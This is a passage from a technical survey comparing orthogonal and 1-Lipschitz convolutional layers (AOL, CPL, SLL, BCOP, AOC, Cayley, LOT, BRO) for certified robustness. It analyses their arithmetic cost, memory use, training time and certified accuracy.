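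AOL does worse in measured training time than these averages suggest. In a network twice as wide, the count is $1.64C$ for AOL and remains $2.01C$ for CPL, yet in two hours of training on CIFAR data AOL completed 83 epochs, SLL 79 and CPL 194. In the smallest network, AOL completed 837 epochs and CPL 836. Prach and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the $c^3$ term, which is surely right about the trend but doesn't explain why AOL falls so far behind CPL.

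Part of the gap may come from multiplications by zero, which the figure $c^3k^4$ excludes. A general-purpose convolution routine that pads the kernel with zeros and computes all $(2k-1)^2$ offsets in full would perform $c^3k^2(2k-1)^2$ products. For a 3 × 3 kernel, that is 225 products per combination of channels instead of 81, which would raise the weight-side computation in the late layer from $1.1C$ to $3.1C$.

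### What the lost singular values cost

Singular values below 1 leave the certificates valid but can make them smaller than necessary, and the three designs shrink different directions. AOL shrinks directions in which columns overlap. CPL with all units active scales a direction in which $W$ has singular value $\sigma$ by $1-2\sigma^2/\|W\|_2^2$. Directions with the largest $\sigma$ are reversed at full length, those with the smallest pass through nearly unchanged, and those with $\sigma$ at about 71% of the norm are mapped to zero. Dividing $W$ by its norm would instead shrink the weakest directions almost to zero, and these may be most of the directions in a trained matrix.

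Meunier and colleagues suspected that this slack lowered CPL's certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, they compared a small CPL network with a ten-layer network built from SOC, an orthogonal layer. The two networks' certified accuracies were within three percentage points of each other at all three radii reported. Under an attack with perturbations of length 0.8, however, CPL was ahead by more than 10%. This pattern is what one would expect if the CPL network's true Lipschitz constant were well below 1, because its predictions would then be more stable than the certificates can show. But the attack took only ten steps, and a stronger one might have narrowed the lead.

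The other expected drawback was vanishing gradients, but Prach and colleagues saw no evidence of them for AOL, CPL or SLL in their equal-time benchmark. Their networks had no batch normalisation and no skip connections apart from those inside the layers, so little else could have prevented the problem. AOL is the clearest case because it has neither orthogonality nor a residual connection. After 24 hours of training on CIFAR-10, its best certified accuracy was 61.5%, the same as BCOP, an orthogonal design.

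This comparison of results did not directly measure gradients in the three layers. But the effect would have been hard to miss, because it did appear in the Sandwich layer, which the same researchers tried and then left out. That layer is also 1-Lipschitz and has a built-in activation. In a small network of Sandwich layers, the gradient norm was 0.18 at the last layer and 0.0000003 at the first.

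Prach and colleagues suggest that whether a layer can pass its input through unchanged matters more than whether it is orthogonal. CPL and SLL can do this through their residual connection, and AOL starts out as the identity. In their benchmark, designs with a skip connection generally did best, followed by those that start as the identity, and two orthogonal designs with neither property came last. Meunier and colleagues had already trained CPL networks of up to 1,000 layers without normalisation or gradient clipping, which fits this explanation. CPL has other training problems, however. Prach and colleagues found it sensitive to its initial weights and lost some of their longer CIFAR-100 runs to numerical errors.

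## Building an orthogonal kernel: BCOP and AOC

AOL, CPL and SLL limit only the largest singular value of a convolution. Forcing every singular value to equal 1 can take fewer arithmetic operations than AOL. BCOP (Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterisation), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2019, builds a 3 × 3 orthogonal kernel from five small orthogonal matrices. Networks using its original code nevertheless trained several times more slowly than those using AOL. Its successor, AOC (Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution), removed most of the extra time by reorganising the calculation.

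### Why orthogonalising the reshaped kernel is not enough

The obvious shortcut is to flatten the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel, orthogonalise it, and reshape the result into a kernel. Li and colleagues call this reshaped kernel orthogonalisation (RKO).

In a one-dimensional convolution with a single channel and the kernel $(0.6, 0.8)$, the flattened kernel is a single row with norm 1, so RKO leaves it unchanged. But the convolution turns a long input of ones into 1.4s, and it shrinks an input that alternates between 1 and −1 to one-fifth of its size. The convolution's singular values range from 0.2 to 1.4.

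The cause is overlap. Each row of the full matrix contains the kernel shifted by one position, so neighbouring rows share an input. Their inner product is $0.6\times0.8=0.48$, but in an orthogonal matrix it would have to be 0. With many channels, write $K_i$ for the $c\times c$ matrix of weights at kernel position $i$. The convolution is orthogonal if

$$\sum_i K_iK_i^\top=I\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_i K_iK_{i+p}^\top=0$$

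for every non-zero offset $p$ at which two copies of the kernel overlap. A 3 × 3 kernel has 24 such offsets, in 12 mirror-image pairs, so there are 13 matrix equations to satisfy. RKO solves only the one on the left.

Boissin, Massena and colleagues (2026) point out in *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* that flattening makes a 3 × 3 convolution with 8 input channels look the same as a 1 × 1 convolution with 72, although only the first has overlapping copies of its kernel.

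RKO can still give valid certificates if each 3 × 3 kernel is then divided by 3, as Li and colleagues do. Every row of the full matrix then has length 1/3, so the singular values have a root mean square of 1/3 when the layer has as many outputs as inputs. The object detector *LipSSD* uses RKO for its standard convolutions, so their singular values need not all be equal.

Orthogonalising the full matrix doesn't solve the problem either, because the result is generally no longer a convolution with a small kernel. For Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises its weight updates, Boissin and colleagues take one orthogonalisation step on the convolution, crop the enlarged kernel back to its original size, and repeat. The result gradually approaches orthogonality, which is good enough for an optimiser's updates, but a certificate would have to account for the remaining error. BCOP avoids the cropping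 by composing small kernels that are orthogonal from the start.

### From small matrices to a 3 × 3 kernel

BCOP needs a differentiable way to turn a free matrix into an orthogonal one. Li and colleagues use the Björck–Bowie iteration,

$$A_{j+1}=A_j\left(I+\tfrac12\big(I-A_j^\top A_j\big)\right),$$

which keeps the singular vectors of $A$ and replaces each singular value $\sigma$ by $(3\sigma-\sigma^3)/2$. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999. To guarantee convergence, implementations first divide the matrix by its spectral norm, which they estimate by power iteration. Brau and colleagues derive the same formula as gradient descent on the squared difference between $A^\top A$ and the identity. It consists entirely of matrix products, which suit GPUs well.

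An orthogonal $c\times c$ matrix, applied separately at each position, is already an orthogonal 1 × 1 convolution. The harder part is to combine neighbouring positions without changing any lengths. For this, BCOP orthogonalises a matrix $R$ with $c$ rows and $c/2$ columns and forms $N=RR^\top$. This $N$ is a projector: it keeps the part of a vector that lies in a certain half of the channel space and removes the rest, while $I-N$ does the opposite. The two together make a 1 × 2 kernel $[N,\;I-N]$, which computes

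$$y_i=N x_i+(I-N)x_{i+1}.$$

With two channels, the simplest choice of $N$ keeps the first channel and removes the second. The convolution leaves the first channel in place and moves the second by one pixel. Moving values does not change their norm. A general $N$ does the same after a rotation of the channels, so half of the rotated channels stay and half move. The offset condition above holds because $N(I-N)=N-N^2=0$.

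BCOP uses circular padding because values that leave the image on one side must re-enter on the other. Zero padding would lose them. Li and colleagues show that a one-dimensional orthogonal convolution with zero padding can only have a kernel of size 1.

The full construction of a $k\times k$ kernel has three steps.

1. Orthogonalise one $c\times c$ matrix $H$ and $2(k-1)$ matrices of size $c\times c/2$, which makes $2k-1$ matrices in total.
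2. Turn each half-width matrix into a projector, and use the projectors to make $k-1$ kernels of size 2 × 1 and $k-1$ of size 1 × 2.
3. Compose these kernels and $H$ into a single kernel.

Step 3 uses block convolution, written $\circledast$. The kernel $B\circledast A$ has the same effect as applying $A$ and then $B$. The calculation is like multiplying two polynomials whose coefficients are matrices. For two kernels of size 1 × 2 it gives

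$$[N_1,\,I-N_1]\circledast[N_2,\,I-N_2]=[N_1N_2,\;\;N_1(I-N_2)+(I-N_1)N_2,\;\;(I-N_1)(I-N_2)],$$

a kernel of size 1 × 3. Each further 1 × 2 kernel adds one to the width and each 2 × 1 kernel adds one to the height, so two of each give a 3 × 3 kernel. The result is orthogonal because every part is.

The layer then applies this kernel as one standard convolution, so with caching, inference needs no extra work.

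### Orthogonal kernels that BCOP cannot reach

The matrices in step 1 have $kc^2$ entries in total, so a 3 × 3 BCOP layer has a third as many free parameters as an ordinary one. Every one-dimensional orthogonal kernel is a composition of this kind if the projectors may have any rank (the number of dimensions they keep), but some two-dimensional orthogonal kernels are not. Li and colleagues give a 2 × 2 example.

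Rank causes a second problem because it is a whole number, which gradient descent cannot change in small steps. The set of orthogonal kernels therefore falls into separate pieces, and training cannot leave the piece it starts in. For 2 × 2 kernels with $c$ channels, Li and colleagues prove there are at least $2(c+1)^2$ pieces, or 33,282 for 128 channels.

BCOP gives every projector rank $c/2$, which keeps training within one piece. Li and colleagues prove that, with twice as many channels, this piece contains every composed kernel of the original width. But doubling the channels multiplies the parameters by 4 and the $c^3$ work by 8. Singla and Feizi list this among BCOP's weaknesses in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021), where they propose a competing orthogonal layer. They also note that errors in the projectors carry over into the finished kernel.

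Despite these restrictions, BCOP beat the alternatives that Li and colleagues tested. In the larger of their two CIFAR-10 networks, BCOP reached a certified accuracy of 58.3% at radius 36/255, compared with 53.6% for division by the spectral norm. Training pushed many singular values close to zero in the layers that used RKO or division by the spectral norm, while those in the BCOP layers stayed at 1.

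### Fewer operations than AOL, but more time

One Björck–Bowie step takes two matrix products. That is $2c^3$ MACs for $H$ and $c^3/2$ for each half-width matrix, or $(k+1)c^3$ for all of them. Composing the kernel takes roughly another $k^3$ products of $c\times c$ matrices. The *Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"* puts the total for $t$ steps at about

$$c^3kt+c^3k^3 .$$

With $k=3$ and $t=3$ this is $36c^3$, less than half of AOL's $81c^3$. The intermediate results take about $36c^2$ values of memory, or $4P$.

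The table compares these counts with the number of epochs each layer completed in two hours of training on CIFAR data. The medium network contains the two worked layers. Each network has twice as many channels as the one before.

| | AOL | BCOP |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-side MACs, early layer | 1.8% of $C$ | 0.8% of $C$ |
| Weight-side MACs, late layer | 112.5% of $C$ | 50% of $C$ |
| Epochs in two hours, extra-small network | 837 | 127 |
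| Epochs in two hours, small network | 763 | 125 |
| Epochs in two hours, medium network | 367 | 94 |
| Epochs in two hours, large network | 83 | 24 |

BCOP was 6.6 times slower than AOL in the smallest network and 3.5 times slower in the largest. More Björck–Bowie steps could explain only a small part of this gap, because even with the 20 steps Li and colleagues used, BCOP's count rises to $87c^3$, which is still close to AOL's.

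Weight-side arithmetic can't have been what made BCOP slow on the two smallest networks. Doubling the channels from one to the other multiplies that arithmetic by 8, yet the number of epochs completed fell only from 127 to 125. By the formula with $t=3$, building all twenty 3 × 3 kernels of the smallest network takes 0.43 billion MACs, less than 5% of one standard convolution in the early layer, but each training step took about a quarter of a second longer than with AOL.

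Every GPU operation has a fixed start-up time, however small the matrices are, and operations on small matrices leave most of the GPU idle. The original BCOP code composes kernels with nested loops, multiplying one pair of matrices at a time. Composing two 2 × 2 kernels this way takes 16 separate matrix products, plus the additions. The orthogonalisation adds a chain of products that must run one after another, and the backward pass then works through the whole sequence again.

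Arithmetic starts to affect training time noticeably in wider networks. BCOP's time per epoch roughly quadrupled from the medium to the large network. Its disadvantage against AOL also narrows with width, because start-up times stay the same while both layers' arithmetic grows.

An operation count that covers only the convolutions can mislead in the other direction, because it leaves out the orthogonal dense layers. When Li and colleagues timed their larger network, a training step took 0.041 seconds with standard layers, 0.120 with RKO and 0.138 with BCOP. The network's largest orthogonal dense layer has 4,096 inputs and 512 outputs, and 20 Björck–Bowie steps on it take at least 43 billion MACs, about 20 times as many as the forward pass of the entire network on a batch of 128 images. The dense layers probably account for much of the slowdown that RKO and BCOP share, and BCOP's more elaborate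 kernels probably account for only the last 0.018 seconds.

### AOC: larger operations and fewer rounds

*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025), by Boissin, Mamalet, Fel and colleagues, keeps BCOP's construction but changes how the GPU computes it. Mainly, it replaces the nested loops of block convolution with a single call to the standard convolution routine.

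To compute $B\circledast A$, AOC treats $B$ as a batch of small images, one for each output channel. It convolves them with a rearranged copy of $A$, using enough zero padding to give the full-size result. This computes all entries of the new kernel at once.

This takes more arithmetic than the loops did. For two 2 × 2 kernels, the result has 3 × 3 positions and the routine performs 4 matrix products at each, which makes 36 products instead of 16. The extra 20 multiply by the added zeros. Even with more than twice the arithmetic, one large operation suits a GPU better than 16 small ones in a row.

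The second change relies on block convolution being associative, $(A\circledast B)\circledast D=A\circledast(B\circledast D)$. The kernels can be combined in pairs, then the results combined in pairs, until one kernel remains. This is a parallel scan, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of kernels. AOC performs all the compositions in a round in one call, using grouped convolution, which handles several independent sets of channels side by side. A 7 × 7 kernel has 13 parts, so this replaces 12 successive compositions with 4 rounds. A 3 × 3 kernel has only 5 parts, so it replaces 4 compositions with 3 rounds, and most of the gain for this kernel size, the most common one, must come from elsewhere.

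Boissin and colleagues also tried replacing the Björck–Bowie iteration. QR factorisation, which makes the columns orthogonal one after another, gave similar speed and accuracy. A Cholesky-based method was clearly faster but less accurate, so it had no net advantage for a given training time. The matrix exponential was slower because it works only on square matrices, so the half-width matrices had to be padded. They kept Björck–Bowie, which also works at reduced numerical precision.

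They report an eightfold reduction in BCOP's overhead in realistic settings. This fits their timings of ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, where the extra training time at batch size 512 fell from 103% to 13%. Both layers used the same number of Björck–Bowie steps, so the gain did not come from looser orthogonalisation, but part of it may come from a different treatment of strided convolutions.

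### Stride without larger matrices

Many networks shrink the image with strided convolutions, which move the kernel $s$ pixels at a time instead of one. BCOP's construction assumes a stride of 1, so Li and colleagues emulate larger strides. They rearrange every $s\times s$ patch of pixels into extra channels at a single position, then apply a stride-1 convolution to the smaller image. The rearrangement loses no information and takes no arithmetic, but the convolution then has $s^2$ times as many input channels.

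The kernel then has $s^2$ times as many parameters, and the matrices to orthogonalise have sides up to $s^2$ times as long. Multiplying two $m\times m$ matrices takes $m^3$ MACs, so the work grows by a factor of $(s^2)^3=s^6$. For the usual stride of 2, the kernel has 4 times the parameters and takes 64 times the work to build. With 128 channels and $t=3$, building an ordinary 3 × 3 kernel takes 75 million MACs. Emulating stride 2 raises the number of channels to 512 and the work to 4.8 billion MACs, half of what the early layer's convolution takes for a whole batch.

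AOC builds a strided kernel directly, and it does so with RKO. RKO fails when shifted copies of the kernel overlap. If the stride equals the kernel size, they don't overlap, the offset equations disappear, and an orthogonal flattened kernel gives an orthogonal convolution. AOC combines such a kernel with one from BCOP:

$$K_{\mathrm{AOC}}=K_{\mathrm{RKO}}\circledast K_{\mathrm{BCOP}} .$$

The RKO kernel has size $s\times s$ and the BCOP kernel has size $k+1-s$ in each direction, so a 3 × 3 kernel with stride 2 is a composition of two 2 × 2 kernels.

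The number of channels between the two maps must be chosen carefully, because composing two semi-orthogonal maps does not always give a semi-orthogonal map. For example, if the first map places a number in the first of two coordinates and the second map keeps only the second coordinate, each has a singular value of 1, but their composition always returns 0. The composition is semi-orthogonal if neither map reduces the number of values, or if neither increases it. For $c_i$ input and $c_o$ output channels, AOC ensures this by using $\max(c_i,\lfloor c_o/s^2\rfloor)$ channels between the maps.

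AOC takes less computation than emulation, but the saving is well short of a factor of $s^6$ because the flattened RKO kernel still has $s^2$ times as many columns as there are channels. For a 3 × 3 layer with stride 2 that goes from 128 to 512 channels, emulation takes the 4.8 billion MACs given above. AOC takes about 1 billion, most of it for orthogonalising one 512 × 512 matrix.

Fewer parameters can also lower accuracy. When Boissin and colleagues replaced BCOP with AOC in Li and colleagues' network, certified accuracy at 36/255 fell from 58.3% to 49.2%. Strided layers hold 84% of that network's convolutional parameters, and for some combinations of channels AOC takes a further shortcut in these layers by applying the stride directly to a BCOP kernel, without an RKO factor. Switching this shortcut off restored the accuracy to 58.3%, but in the ResNet-34 test it raised the extra training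 time from 13% to 21%. A much larger AOC network with the shortcut on reached 64.3%, so a larger network can make up for the lost parameters if there is enough memory and time to train it.

Grouped convolutions reduce the weight-side work further. With $g$ groups, AOC builds $g$ independent kernels with $c/g$ channels each, and the $c^3$ terms shrink to $g(c/g)^3=c^3/g^2$. The convolution's arithmetic falls only by a factor of $g$, so the relative overhead falls. Dilation, which spreads the kernel's weights apart to cover a wider area, adds no construction work, because an orthogonal kernel stays orthogonal when dilated if the padding is adjusted to match. *LipSSD* uses AOC for the one layer that needs dilation.

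### What Orthogonium adds

The Orthogonium library uses AOC as its default convolution and offers several other designs through the same interface, so users can swap layers without rewriting the network. The library's 1.13-fold running time at batch size 256 was obtained with AOC, whereas the earlier ResNet-34 test reached that figure only at batch size 512.

Boissin and colleagues also use block convolution to improve other designs in the library. SLL, for example, has no stride and cannot change the number of channels. One could add an orthogonal convolution before it and a strided one after it, but each would add work on every input and another set of activations to store. Orthogonium instead merges the extra kernels with SLL's own once per batch, so the layers are composed through their weights rather than on each input. If all the original kernels are 2 × 2, the merged block has two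 3 × 3 convolutions on one branch and a single strided 3 × 3 convolution on the other.

The library also contributes tests. For 8 × 8 images, they build the full matrix of a convolution and compute all its singular values, over many combinations of kernel size, stride, channels, groups and dilation. Separate tests measure how much the nonlinear layers can stretch distances. These revealed an error in the original code of HouseHolder, an activation function that reflects pairs of values. A missing factor of $1/\sqrt2$ allowed each activation layer to stretch distances by up to $\sqrt2$, so the certified radii of a network with ten such layers could have been up to 32 times too large.

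## Orthogonalising in the frequency domain: Cayley, LOT and BRO

BCOP and AOC build a small kernel from parts that are already orthogonal, while Cayley, LOT (Layer-wise Orthogonal Training) and BRO (Block Reflector Orthogonal layer) give up the small kernel and work in the frequency domain. There, a convolution splits into many small matrices, one for each frequency, and the layer can orthogonalise each matrix separately with a method meant for dense layers. But the number of matrices grows with the image size, and the layer has to convert its inputs to frequencies and back, even after training.

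### One small matrix per frequency

A Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves. If the image wraps around at its edges, as with BCOP's circular padding, a convolution changes each wave's height and shifts it sideways but keeps its frequency the same. With one channel, a single complex number per frequency therefore describes the whole convolution. The number's magnitude is the factor by which the convolution multiplies the wave's height, and its angle gives the shift.

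Take the kernel $(0.6, 0.8)$ from the discussion of RKO and apply it to a ring of four positions, so that $y_i=0.6x_i+0.8x_{i+1}$. Four frequencies fit on the ring, and the convolution multiplies them by

$$1.4,\qquad 0.6+0.8i,\qquad -0.2,\qquad 0.6-0.8i .$$

The magnitudes 1.4, 1, 0.2 and 1 are the convolution's singular values. Dividing each number by its magnitude makes every singular value 1. Transforming the result back gives the kernel $(0.3,\,0.9,\,-0.3,\,0.1)$. The squares of its entries sum to 1, and its inner product with every shifted copy of itself is 0, so the new convolution is orthogonal. But the kernel now has four entries instead of two and covers the whole ring.

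With $c$ channels, each frequency has a $c\times c$ matrix instead of a single number. The layer works as follows.

1. Pad the $k\times k$ kernel with zeros to the size of the image, $s\times s$, and take the Fourier transform of each of its $c^2$ slices. This gives one complex $c\times c$ matrix for each of $s^2$ frequencies.
2. Orthogonalise each matrix. For a complex matrix $W$ this means $W^*W=I$, where $W^*$ is the transpose with the sign of every imaginary part reversed.
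3. Take the Fourier transform of each input channel.
4. At each frequency, multiply the vector of $c$ channel values by the matrix for that frequency.
5. Transform the result back to pixels.

Trockman and Kolter (2021) introduced this scheme for trainable orthogonal layers in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*. The scheme works because the Fourier transform, suitably scaled, preserves lengths. Steps 3 and 5 therefore leave the norm unchanged, and so does step 4 if every matrix is orthogonal. Trockman and Kolter also proved that the output is real, although the intermediate steps use complex numbers.

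In the early layer, this replaces a 32,768-row matrix with 256 matrices of size 128 × 128. The work of orthogonalising a matrix grows with the cube of its side, so the 256 small matrices take 65,536 times less work in total than the large one. This is still much more work than BCOP, which builds one kernel from five small matrices whatever the image size. On a 32 × 32 image, the frequency-domain approach would need 1,024 matrices for the same 128 channels.

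Padding also enlarges the kernel, from $c^2k^2$ to $s^2c^2$ values. The kernel grows from 0.15 million to 4.19 million values in the early layer, and from 2.36 million to 4.19 million in the late layer. The padded sizes are equal because the network halves $s$ whenever it doubles $c$.

In return, the number of operations on the inputs does not depend on the kernel size. Step 4 takes $c^2$ operations per frequency and example, or $bs^2c^2$ in total, which is $C/k^2$. For a 3 × 3 kernel, this is a ninth of a standard convolution. Trockman and Kolter used this to try several kernel sizes, and found 5 × 5 more accurate than 3 × 3, while 7 × 7 and 9 × 9 were slightly worse.

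However, the operations are complex, and each complex multiplication takes four real ones. For real inputs and weights, the matrices come in pairs that differ only in the sign of their imaginary parts, so the layer needs to compute only about half of them. Step 4 therefore takes about $2bs^2c^2$ real MACs, or 22% of $C$. The Fourier transforms add little arithmetic as long as $c$ is larger than $\log_2 s^2$, which is 8 in the early layer.

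Transforming the matrices back into an ordinary kernel after step 2 would avoid all this, but as Brau and colleagues point out, that kernel has full spatial support, like the four-entry kernel on the ring, and applying it pixel by pixel takes far too much computation. In the early layer, a 16 × 16 kernel would take 28 times as many MACs as a 3 × 3 one.

### Cayley: one inverse per frequency

Trockman and Kolter orthogonalise each matrix with the Cayley transform. From a free matrix $B$ they form $A=B-B^*$, which satisfies $A^*=-A$, and then

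$$Q=(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}.$$

The inverse always exists, because the eigenvalues of $A$ are purely imaginary, so adding 1 to them can never give zero. To see that $Q$ is orthogonal, use $A^*=-A$ to get $Q^*=(I-A)^{-1}(I+A)$. Then

$$Q^*Q=(I-A)^{-1}(I+A)(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}=I,$$

since $I+A$ and $I-A$ can trade places in a product. A small example is

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}\quad\Rightarrow\quad Q=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

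a rotation by 53 degrees. Replacing 0.5 by 1 gives a quarter turn, and larger values approach a half turn without ever reaching it. In general, the transform produces every orthogonal matrix except those with an eigenvalue of −1. Multiplying $Q$ by a fixed diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s would reach the missing matrices, but Trockman and Kolter saw no improvement when they chose the signs at random.

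The transform takes one inverse and one matrix product for each of about $s^2/2$ matrices, so the weight-side cost is about $s^2c^3$ MACs. Compared with the work on the inputs,

$$\frac{s^2c^3}{bs^2c^2}=\frac{c}{b},$$

which is 0.5 in the early layer and 2 in the late layer. The image size cancels, because a larger image adds frequencies on both sides. Only the batch can make the weight side less important, and at a batch size of 32 the two ratios become 4 and 16.

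BCOP's construction takes $36c^3$ MACs, so Cayley takes seven times as many in the early layer, where $s^2=256$, and fewer than half as many in the late layer, where $s^2=16$. If each complex MAC counts as four real ones, Cayley takes more in both layers. But Cayley's matrices are independent, so a GPU can process them all at once, whereas BCOP has to compose its small kernels in sequence. Trockman and Kolter estimate that with full parallelism Cayley's time would grow like that of a single $c\times c$ inverse plus the Fourier transforms.

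For the backward pass, the layer stores the transformed kernel, the inverse and the final product, at about $s^2c^2/2$ values each, or 6.3 million in total for either of the worked layers. The layer is very close to exactly orthogonal even in 32-bit arithmetic. When Trockman and Kolter ran random inputs through layers that did not reduce the number of channels, the output norm stayed within 0.001% of the input norm.

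A strided convolution has no inverse, so the Cayley layer emulates stride 2 by rearranging pixels into channels, as BCOP does. The overhead is smaller than in BCOP because, when the numbers of input and output channels differ, the layer only inverts matrices of the smaller size. For example, a stride-2 layer from 128 to 256 channels maps 512 rearranged channels to 256, so it inverts 256 × 256 matrices.

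In Li and colleagues' larger CIFAR-10 network, Cayley reached a certified accuracy of 59.2% at radius 36/255, against 58.3% for BCOP and 57.5% for RKO, averaged over five runs. The ranking is believable, but the gaps are small for methods that treat singular values so differently, which also surprised Trockman and Kolter. They gained another 0.8 points of certified accuracy by scaling the Cayley network's Lipschitz constant down to 0.85, but lost one point of ordinary accuracy.

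### LOT: ten Newton steps at every frequency

The Cayley transform has no particular tendency to stay close to the matrix it starts from. Xu, Li and Li (2022), in *LOT*, use a map that does. For a free matrix $V$ it is

$$W=(VV^*)^{-1/2}V .$$

The inverse square root $(VV^*)^{-1/2}$ is the matrix whose square is the inverse of $VV^*$. Then $WW^*=(VV^*)^{-1/2}\,VV^*\,(VV^*)^{-1/2}=I$. The map keeps the singular vectors of $V$ and sets all its singular values to 1. In the ring example, this meant dividing each number by its magnitude. The map leaves an orthogonal $V$ unchanged, so it can produce every orthogonal matrix. Multiplying $V$ by a positive constant does not change the result.

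Xu and colleagues compute the inverse square root with Newton's iteration. They write $G=VV^*$, start from $Y_0=G$ and $Z_0=I$, and repeat

$$Y_{j+1}=\tfrac12Y_j(3I-Z_jY_j),\qquad Z_{j+1}=\tfrac12(3I-Z_jY_j)Z_j .$$

$Z_j$ converges to $G^{-1/2}$ if $\|I-G\|_2<1$, and rescaling $V$ beforehand ensures this. If $V$ is the single number 0.5, then $G$ is 0.25, and the first five values of $Z_j$ are 1, 1.375, 1.738, 1.951 and 1.998, which approach 2. Multiplying these by $V$ gives 0.5, 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999.

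These are the values that the Björck–Bowie iteration produced from the same starting point. The agreement also holds for matrices, because each Newton step changes the singular values by the same rule. LOT therefore orthogonalises the matrix at every frequency in the same way that BCOP orthogonalises five small matrices.

Xu and colleagues use ten steps. The *Technical Appendix of "1-Lipschitz Layers Compared"* counts $4s^2$ matrix products per step, so the weight-side cost for $t$ steps is $4s^2c^3t$. The ratio to the work on the inputs is

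$$\frac{4s^2c^3t}{bs^2c^2}=\frac{4ct}{b}=\frac{40c}{b},$$

or 20 in the early layer and 80 in the late one. There is room to reduce this. Both update rules contain the same product $Z_jY_j$, so three products per step are enough, and skipping the mirror-image frequencies would halve the number again. The cost would fall to $1.5s^2c^3t$, which is still 15 times Cayley's.

Memory is as much of a problem as arithmetic. The backward pass needs the intermediate matrices from all ten steps, which hold $4s^2c^2t=168$ million values per layer. At 4 bytes per value, they take 0.67 GB in both the early and the late layer, or twice that with ordinary 8-byte complex numbers. The kernel itself takes 0.6 MB in the early layer.

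To avoid the effects of circular padding, Xu and colleagues surround the image with zeros before the transform and cut the border off afterwards, so that whatever wraps around comes from the border rather than from the opposite edge of the image. This requires more computation and memory. With a 3 × 3 kernel, the early layer's 16 × 16 positions become 18 × 18, or 27% more. The late layer's 4 × 4 become 6 × 6, so everything proportional to $s^2$, including the stored matrices, increases by a factor of 2.25. Cutting off the border also discards the part of the signal that has spread into it, so the layer no longer preserves distances exactly, although it still never increases them.

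Xu and colleagues found deep LOT networks hard to train, so they initialised most layers to the identity and replaced each intermediate layer $f$ with the average of its input and output, $\tfrac12x+\tfrac12f(x)$. This average is 1-Lipschitz, but it preserves the length of $x$ only if $f(x)=x$, so the network loses much of the orthogonality that LOT uses so much computation to enforce. Averaging still raised the certified accuracy of a 20-layer network at radius 36/255 from 62.1% to 63.5%. This is consistent with Prach and colleagues' suggestion that letting the input pass easily through the layer matters more than orthogonality.

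### BRO: reflecting part of the channel space

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, avoid both the iteration and the full-size inverse. Their free matrix $V$ has $c$ rows but only $n<c$ columns, and the orthogonal matrix is

$$W=I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top .$$

Write $\Pi=V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$. The proof that $W$ is orthogonal takes three lines:

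$$\Pi^2=V(V^\top V)^{-1}(V^\top V)(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top=\Pi,$$

$$W^\top=I-2\Pi^\top=I-2\Pi=W,$$

$$W^\top W=(I-2\Pi)^2=I-4\Pi+4\Pi^2=I .$$

$\Pi$ is a projector like those in BCOP, and the part of a vector that it keeps lies in the space spanned by the columns of $V$. Subtracting that part twice reverses it, so $W$ acts as a mirror: it flips $n$ directions and leaves the other $c-n$ alone. With $V=(1,2)^\top$, for example, it is

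$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\\-0.8&-0.6\end{pmatrix},$$

which turns $(1,2)$ into $(-1,-2)$ and leaves $(2,-1)$ unchanged. If $V$ were square and invertible, every direction would flip and $W$ would be $-I$ whatever the weights, so there would be nothing to train. That is why $n$ has to be smaller than $c$.

The convolutional version applies the formula at each frequency, with $V^*$ in place of $V^\top$. The matrix to invert is only $n\times n$, and the largest remaining product, which forms $\Pi$, takes $c^2n$ operations instead of $c^3$. With $\kappa=n/c$, Lai and colleagues give the weight-side computation as $\kappa s^2c^3$, so its ratio to the computation on the inputs is $\kappa c/b$. For $n=c/8$, this ratio is 0.06 in the early layer and 0.25 in the late layer. The formula is exact apart from rounding, so users don't have to choose a number of iterations.

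Lai and colleagues tabulate the operation counts and memory use of four orthogonal layers. Only SOC, which applies a series of $t$ convolutions to the inputs, works on pixels.

| | Input-side MACs | Weight-side MACs | Input-side memory | Weight-side memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $C$ | none | $M$ | $P$ |
| SOC | $tC$ | $c^2k^2t$ | $tM$ | $P$ |
| LOT | $bs^2c^2$ | $4s^2c^3t$ | $3M$ | $4s^2c^2t$ |
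| Cayley | $bs^2c^2$ | $s^2c^3$ | $2.5M$ | $1.5s^2c^2$ |
| BRO | $bs^2c^2$ | $\kappa s^2c^3$ | $2.5M$ | $2s^2c^2$ |

For the two worked layers, with ten iterations for LOT and $n=c/2$ for BRO, the formulas give these totals, with memory in millions of values:

| | Cayley | LOT | BRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACs, early layer | $0.17C$ | $2.33C$ | $0.14C$ |
| MACs, late layer | $0.33C$ | $9.00C$ | $0.22C$ |
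| Memory, early layer | 27.3 | 192.9 | 29.4 |
| Memory, late layer | 11.5 | 174.1 | 13.6 |

The memory figures overstate BRO's memory use. They count four full-size matrices per frequency, but when $n$ is small, only the last, $W$, is full-size. With $n=c/8$, BRO's weight-side memory use is closer to $0.64s^2c^2$, less than half of Cayley's.

### What a reflection cannot do

A BRO layer is a reflection, so applying it twice returns the original input. A single BRO layer therefore cannot shift the whole image by one pixel, because applying it twice would shift the image by two pixels. It also cannot rotate two channels into each other by 53 degrees, which the Cayley layer did in the example above.

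An orthogonal 128 × 128 matrix has $128\cdot127/2=8{,}128$ degrees of freedom. A reflection depends only on which $n$-dimensional space it flips, so it has $n(c-n)$. For $c=128$, that is 1,792 when $n=16$ and 4,096 when $n=64$, so even the best choice of $n$ gives up about half the degrees of freedom. The value of $n$ is also fixed in advance, like the rank of BCOP's projectors.

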